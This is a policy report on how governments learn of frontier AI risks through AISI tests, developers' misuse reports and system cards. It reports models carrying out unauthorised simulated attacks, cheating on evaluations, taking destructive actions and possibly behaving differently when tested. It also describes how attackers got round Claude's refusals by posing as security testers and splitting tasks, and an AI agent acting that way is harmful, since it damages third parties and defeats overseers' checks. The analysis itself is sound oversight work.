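In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that a few outsiders had gained access to on the day Anthropic announced it. The main test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

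AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the limits of this result. The practice network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

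Within eight months, AISI had built and tested models on a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Both AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), caution that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so ordinary users should not be able to get the same performance.

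Models have also improved faster than the institute forecast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government that relied only on published tests, or on last year's, would have had badly outdated information.

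Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether it would carry out cyberattacks without being told to. Another AI model simulated the surroundings so that nothing real could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which AISI published in September, says that the institute was looking for behaviour already seen in real incidents that summer. The test could show officials whether a known problem was getting worse, but the problem itself had been discovered by accident.

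Safeguards have done poorly in other tests. In 2024 AISI found that even basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of publicly available models, and in February 2026 it described an automated method that worked against the best-defended systems. Test scores can also be misleading, because a model that takes a shortcut to the answer may have less skill than its score suggests, or a different skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

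### What testers cannot see

A government that tests a model learns what the model can do under particular conditions at a particular time. Companies would find it hard to supply this valuable knowledge convincingly by themselves. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. The Bletchley agreement was meant to make this sort of early warning possible.

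But release is late to test a model, because a developer may use it internally well before selling it, including to write code for the next one. In October 2026 UK AISI wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The following month it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage. A test timed to a product launch would miss an accident during training and any model that the company never launched.

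By July 2026 AISI was stress-testing the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. It has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A government could learn from this work how likely a company is to catch a control incident. But AISI still needs an invitation to do the work, and its tests do not alert anyone to incidents that have happened.

There is also no sign that the agreements require companies to report later incidents. NIST says they support information-sharing and testing after release, which might include discussing something that went wrong. The texts are secret, so one of them could contain a firmer duty to report.

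In August 2026 AISI also disclosed an accident in its own testing, in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. For about a week before that, the pause had overlapped with the White House's request to withhold new models, so Britain had unusually little information about frontier models when officials had most reason to want it.

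### The case for secrecy

"Commercial sensitivities" is a weak reason to keep an agreement secret, but companies have better reasons to keep test results confidential. Publishing results from an unreleased model would reveal the company's plans to competitors, and a detailed account of how testers defeated its safeguards would help attackers. Developers are also more likely to give an institute a model with its safeguards removed if they trust the institute not to publish what it finds.

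Critics reply that the public then has to take both the company and the government at their word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The MPs who wanted to name companies that refused pre-release testing in 2024 had a similar worry, as did the parliamentarians who later wrote to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

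Separating the test results from the rules for testing resolves much of this disagreement. There are good reasons to withhold an attack method or the existence of an unreleased model. Those reasons hardly apply to how long a test lasts, whether a company must report incidents, or which released models nobody tested. The US government's refusal to publish its own framework is especially hard to justify on these grounds, since a document meant for several competing companies is unlikely to contain any one company's secrets.

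AISI also needs the goodwill of the companies it tests. A company embarrassed by a report can stop sending models, and the institute might soften or delay its findings to avoid this. Two reports from autumn 2026 are modestly reassuring. AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and two months later it reported on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the safeguards off, which it could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's help.

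## Published reports on misuse by states and criminals, from February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had disrupted five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. All five had been using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) was OpenAI's first threat report, meaning a developer's published account of misuse it has detected and stopped.

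The hackers mostly used the models for routine work. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the Russian group, which Microsoft ties to the military intelligence service GRU, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text probably meant for phishing emails to them. The Iranian group wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Microsoft had found no significant attack that used the models, and OpenAI said GPT-4 gave hackers only a little more help than existing tools did.

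Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups by the accounts and infrastructure they used, and it passed its observations to OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its users. Microsoft also published principles in which it promised to alert other AI providers promptly when it saw a hacking group using their services, to exchange information with unspecified "stakeholders", and to inform the public. OpenAI described a similar approach. Neither company mentioned telling a government about the five groups in its announcement, but this is only weak evidence that they told none, because "stakeholders" could include officials.

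### At least twenty reports

By November 2026 OpenAI had published at least ten threat reports, Google six and Anthropic four. OpenAI's second, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), came out in May 2024 and covered campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Dark Reading reported that OpenAI had disrupted five state-backed operations (*OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). That October, OpenAI said in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and networks since January.

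OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers ten cases from the previous three months. Four probably originated in China, according to a passage that Schneier (2025) quotes in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*. The OpenAI report also describes a probable job scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines, and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. The contents page of OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case-study headings, from romance scams to Chinese "cyber special operations".

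OpenAI's later reports in 2026 covered fewer cases. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers only two, but has separate sections on who ran each operation, what the operators reported internally and what effect the operation had. In 2024, OpenAI described each hacking group in a single sentence.

Google has more kinds of evidence to draw on. It published its first analysis in January 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated it in November, and four more editions followed in 2026. The May 2026 edition draws on Gemini, Google's own research and Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, including attacks that use other companies' models. That month Google announced the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to develop. A zero-day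 exploit takes advantage of a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google said its discovery "may have prevented" a large attack.

Anthropic's reports have grown the most. Its November 2025 report was 13 pages long and covered a single campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The report covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons development and the copying of Anthropic's own models. Malpedia, a malware index hosted by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, lists 37 group designations under the report. The report's cases have ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

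| Report | Cases or groups | Countries named include |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | 5 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | China, Cambodia, Philippines, Russia, Iran |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | China |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | China |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | Russia |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 37 | China, Russia, Iran, Yemen |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 | Russia, Iran |

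These numbers are a poor guide to how much misuse there was, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the "most notable and novel" it has identified, not as typical misuse. It gives a better indication of volume in a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. One group can hold many accounts, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 37 groups.

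### From detection to publication

A case usually begins with an automated alarm, an investigator's search or a tip from another company. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, while OpenAI's first cases depended on tips from Microsoft. The developer then bans the accounts. An immediate ban protects victims, but it also warns the attacker and stops the developer from seeing what he is doing.

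Investigators also try to identify who was behind the accounts, and can compare the users' language, targets and methods with what security firms know about established groups. Sometimes the users reveal a lot themselves. The Russians in OpenAI's October 2026 case mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Such reports are valuable evidence, but people may exaggerate to their bosses. One of the operations in that case claimed to have drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI therefore investigated the campaigns' reach itself.

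Governments hear about a case directly only if the company notifies victims and authorities, usually before publication. Companies reveal very little about these notifications. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had notified "relevant authorities". In September 2026 it wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had shared information on both of its October 2026 cases with the authorities. Neither company named an agency or gave a date in these statements.

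The vagueness of "authorities" matters most when a foreign government is the victim. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group also targeted ministries and military intelligence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Basu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that an Iran-linked operation had used Claude to help target American naval forces. "Authorities" could mean all of the governments affected or only the FBI. An official in the North African country would want to know which, because a spy can still use stolen identity records long after the company has banned his account.

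Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the public may have waited nine months to hear about the earliest cases. The delay does little harm if Anthropic promptly warned the victims and the authorities, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best known of these cases is one that Anthropic published in November 2025. In mid-September the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that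 a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work. The attackers got around this training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and telling the model it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

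Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It does not define a unit for either figure. In two examples in the report, Claude worked for one to six hours, while a person spent two to 20 minutes reviewing and approving the results. The human share of working time in those examples was about 1 to 14 percent. The human share was surely larger when measured by importance, since a person decided whom to attack and what to steal.

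The company's main evidence of autonomy is the pace, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than any person could type instructions. But an ordinary script can also send requests quickly, so the pace alone does not show how much judgment the model supplied. The model's work was also less reliable than the percentage might suggest. Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

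Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. At least one government therefore heard within about ten days, comparable to the week Google took to call the FBI about Linwei Ding. The report does not identify that government or indicate whether Anthropic told every country whose agencies were targets. It also gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed.

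Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after detection. By then it had improved its automated classifiers for detecting hacking and had begun developing systems to give earlier warning. The report does not explain why Anthropic published when it did. Some delay is reasonable, because victims need time to remove intruders and an early announcement could lead the attackers to destroy evidence.

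### Evidence that outsiders can check

The November 2025 report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an attacker's network addresses or the digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to check whether the same attacker has attacked them. A security team at a chemical company could therefore learn from the report that similar companies were at risk, but not whether its own had been attacked.

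Anthropic may have given indicators to authorities and partners privately. It did better in its September 2026 report, which Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, contrasted with OpenAI's reporting because it supplied indicators along with detailed analysis. However, attackers also read these reports and can change their tools in response. The Russian group in that report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it if they did. Against such a group, a published list of file fingerprints may go out of date within days, so a fast private warning is worth more than a thorough public report.

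Attribution is harder to fix because the evidence is mostly in the company's logs, which contain customers' data and the company's detection methods. An outsider has to take the conclusion largely on trust. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the 2025 campaign, but the published report does not set out the evidence. The campaign relied mainly on freely available tools, which many groups could have used. The attribution may still be right, but a government should want to see the logs before it accuses another state.

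Other evidence sometimes supports a company's account. In July 2026 Microsoft published an investigation of hackers who used hotel Wi-Fi systems to target travellers. Two months later Anthropic described the same method and linked the Russian group it had observed to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Martin, Microsoft had made a similar link. This lends some support to Anthropic's attribution, but the two attributions are not fully independent because Anthropic had read Microsoft's report.

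OpenAI's August 2026 case has a different kind of support, which comes from researchers' statements. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers confirmed the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Their statements are good evidence that the institute was deceptive, but little evidence about whether Russians ran it.

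Attribution may also be getting less certain. Anthropic warned in its September report that a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign of state involvement, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to need a skilled team. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated research found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. An investigator in 2023 might reasonably have attributed that output to an intelligence service.

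### Reports as advertising

Threat reports make their publishers look vigilant, and sometimes make their products look powerful. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic justifies continuing to develop models that can be misused in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and adds that its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's summary of its November 2026 findings, promotes a security product built on Gemini while reporting that attackers are turning to autonomous methods.

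OpenAI's reports can serve its interests too. The company needs more data centres, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also covers a network that spread claims, which OpenAI calls "entirely false", that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI may have described both operations accurately, but a reader could still conclude that worries about electricity bills are foreign propaganda, even though OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns.

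The reports are more than marketing. The same June report found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and Anthropic disclosed Claude's invented results when it could have omitted them. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft played down what the models could do for hackers. But a company that fears regulation may also want its model to seem of little use to criminals, so the tone of a report is weak evidence either way.

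Later evidence supports the claim that AI can run much of an attack. Google reported a shift to autonomous attacks a year after Anthropic did, and in AISI's 2026 tests, models completed long simulated attacks without human help. This makes the 2025 account more believable, but it does not verify the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, used social media to defend the September 2026 report. He predicted that some journalists would write that Claude had been used for harm without adding that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote. Google publishes such reports too, so he has a stake in how people receive them, but his worry is fair because a developer can avoid embarrassing findings by never looking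 for misuse.

### Why companies disclose misuse so regularly

The companies published at least twenty reports on misuse in under three years, a far better record than they have for disclosing breaches of their own systems. This fits the guess that their incentives make them most forthcoming about misuse. In these reports, the developer appears as the defender who caught an outsider, often a foreign one. The state-linked groups above worked mainly for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so exposing them pleases the US government and loses an American company few customers. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes the work as part of the company's mission to stop "authoritarian regimes" from misusing AI. A company would find it much harder to decide whether to report misuse by an agency of its own government or by a large corporate customer.

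The company also controls the timing. It publishes after closing the accounts, so it can announce the problem and its solution together, whereas after a breach or a control incident it may have no solution to announce.

Two other factors may help explain why companies report more misuse than breaches. Misuse is much more common than a serious breach, so companies have more of it to report even if they are equally willing to disclose both. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. Some investigators were also used to publishing their findings in earlier jobs. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, previously led threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), and had spent years exposing foreign election interference. An investigator with that background will probably want to publish, and a company that hires him presumably expects him to.

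### Misuse that stays out of the reports

A company can report only the misuse it detects, and the most careful attackers are the hardest to detect. Some use a legitimate customer's access. In one of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Others spread their work across several companies' models, so each developer sees only part of it, and that part may look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator did this. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

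A company may also detect misuse, ban the account, decide that the matter is too small or too uncertain for the police, and close the file. The phrase "where appropriate" allows for this but does not show how often it happens. Martin noted that the September 2026 report gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts does not show how many cases it referred to the authorities, and its published case studies could have looked much the same whether it had referred eight or 800.

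Sending every suspicious account to the police would expose innocent customers and make the serious cases harder to find. Automated systems make mistakes, and a legitimate security tester can look very much like the spies who pretended to be testers in 2025. But a company could publish the number of cases it referred, the countries it told and the typical delay without identifying anybody. Those figures would help most with users who belong to no known group, such as someone who seems to be planning violence, because the company may be the only one looking for them.

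## System cards published, delayed and missing, 2024 to 2026

A threat report describes harm that a developer has already found. Most governments depend on system cards to learn what harm a new model might do. A system card is the developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Google and some other companies call it a model card.

System cards vary a lot in length and content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September, is one of the fuller ones. It covers the model's ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems and speed up AI research. It also covers how the model responds to harmful requests, how it behaves as an agent, and how likely it is to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic reports test results and gives its judgment of them, for example that the risk of catastrophic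 harm from the model's misbehaviour is "low".

A government with pre-deployment access to a model can compare the system card with its own measurements. Most governments have no such access, and even Britain can lose it. Anthropic did not give AISI pre-deployment access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so British officials had to start with the company's own account of the model. Officials also get a system card when everyone else does, typically on the day of release, so even one published on time gives them no time to prepare.

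### Promises without a deadline

The practice of publishing system cards rests on voluntary promises. In the White House commitments of July 2023, developers pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best models of the time, according to Fortune (2025); the pledge did not cover weaker models.

Sixteen companies, including all six of the main developers, made a broader promise on 21 May 2024, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised to explain how, "if at all",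 governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

The companies could withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share this information "as appropriate" with trusted parties, including their home governments. For all six main developers, the home government is that of the United States, where they are headquartered. Other governments can count on little beyond what the companies publish. The signatories had a deadline for publishing their general safety policies but set none for reporting on a new model.

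### Release dates and report dates

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that does research online, without a safety report. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but did not publish the report until 22 days later, according to TIME. If the testing was complete at release, OpenAI could presumably have published the main results then.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, also without a report. The model card came out 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave the first public details of specific tests. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.

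Google said it had not published a card because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. She said experimental releases were limited and meant for gathering feedback. Days earlier, however, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

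OpenAI had a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, another 2025 model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This is a fair reading of the promises, since the White House pledge covered only models that advanced the state of the art and the Seoul commitments have a similar limit. But a weaker model can still matter to a government, because a cheaper one may reach more people, including more criminals.

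xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had yet to publish any safety report by 29 August, TIME reported. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but Nolan found it about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Released | First safety report | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | 22 days | Testing was "rigorous" |
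| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days (34 to the detailed version) | "Experimental" release |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 2025 | None planned | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | At least 29 days | None reported |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None | Not needed |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None | Not needed |
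| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | None | Not needed |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their system cards on time in all three of the 2026 cases, which shows that a company can publish on the day of release even when it releases models often. Anthropic published cards dated 30 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September, and another by 11 November. The three cases don't show whether Google, Meta or xAI improved.

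Cards published on time also differ in how much they contain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, compared the two releases of 5 February in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. He reported that Anthropic published 212 pages and OpenAI much less. Cards can also change after publication, so officials who rely on them need to check for new versions. OpenAI (2026), for example, added information to its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April.

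### The letter to Google DeepMind

In a letter of 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in breach of promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names.

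They asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, even if the company calls it experimental. They also wanted a timetable for future safety reports and, for each release, a list of the governments and other outsiders that had tested the model, and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks", some by AISI and other outside testers. But Google told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. The statement that TIME and Fortune quoted included no timetable for future reports.

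The signatories had a weaker case on lateness than their language suggests, because Google had not promised to publish by any particular date. It also had not clearly promised at Seoul to let AISI test the model first. Companies at Seoul agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American, not British. Late access for AISI is harder to reconcile with the Bletchley agreement to work together on testing before release. It was also a step back for Google DeepMind, which in spring 2024 had been ahead of its rivals in giving AISI access before release.

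The complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how governments took part in their risk assessments. Google's April card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any, and Google did not answer an earlier press question about whether governments had tested the model. It confirmed AISI's role to TIME in an article published 157 days after the release. Naming a tester reveals no attack method and few commercial secrets, so the exceptions in the Seoul text hardly justify the delay.

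The parliamentarians who signed the letter could embarrass Google, but they had no penalty to threaten because the company's promise was voluntary. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group knew of apparent violations by other companies and chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

By February 2026, a new California law, SB 53, required large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so breaking a safety promise could have legal consequences. Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, the American watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law.

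The dispute concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

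OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

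The evidence on autonomy was thin as well. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity but treated it as High out of caution, whereas on autonomy, where it was also unsure, it assumed the answer that required fewer safeguards. This difference makes OpenAI's defence less convincing, though it does not prove that the company broke the law, because a company may write different standards of proof into its own policy.

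California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known. A violation could bring a fine of millions of dollars.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was on time, with the same date as the model's release, so critics could compare the company's policy with its conduct almost immediately. A watchdog has much less to work with when a company publishes a thin card or none, so the law creates an awkward incentive to disclose less.

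### Grading disclosure from outside

The best-known outside assessment of developers' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have run since 2023. They score each developer out of 100 by checking its disclosures against a list of indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used in training.

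Part of that fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025, as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, acknowledges. They also graded xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and adding companies can lower an average even if no other company's score changes. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the new entrants cannot explain, though the new indicators might explain some of the drop.

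A company's business model also seems to affect how open it is. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* divides the 13 companies into four that sell mainly to other businesses, two that serve consumers and seven that do both. The four business suppliers were considerably more open, and they averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on what goes into building a model. Corporate customers may demand such information before they sign a contract, but four companies are too few to establish this.

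An index of this kind can show which subjects the whole industry is secretive about, and it makes companies easier to compare. It cannot establish that a disclosure is true or that a model is safe. A company that openly describes a dangerous model may score better than one that says little about a harmless one. An annual score is also a poor measure of timeliness, because by the end of the year a card published 22 days late is as complete as one published on time.

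Page counts are an even cruder measure of disclosure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic had published about 150 pages on the model, while Google had published a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. But he complained that both companies described tests and then withheld the results.

### What the fullest cards admit

Some long system cards contain unflattering findings. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also handled long conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that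 the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

Some cards give rates, which are more useful than verbal descriptions but depend heavily on the test, so a single rate can mislead officials. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models would take destructive actions on working computer systems. Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, which replayed coding sessions with part of the model's response already filled in, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases.

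Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model on its automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated situations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but cautioned that the testing still had limits. One is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as an uncertainty that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

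A system card's conclusions can become outdated after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rated the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions as "very low". The company gave the same rating to Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported no new concerns. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to revise the rating publicly, but a government still relying on the July card would have underestimated the risk.

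Outside testers can make a card more credible if their role is clear. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, contributed to the Opus 5.5 card. It had ten business days of access and was not paid, and Anthropic could edit its summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR studied whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research. It did not assess whether the model was well behaved or check Anthropic's compliance with its own thresholds. Anthropic wrote in the card that external testing was "consistent" with its judgment on AI research, which is accurate but a weaker endorsement than a hurried reader might assume.

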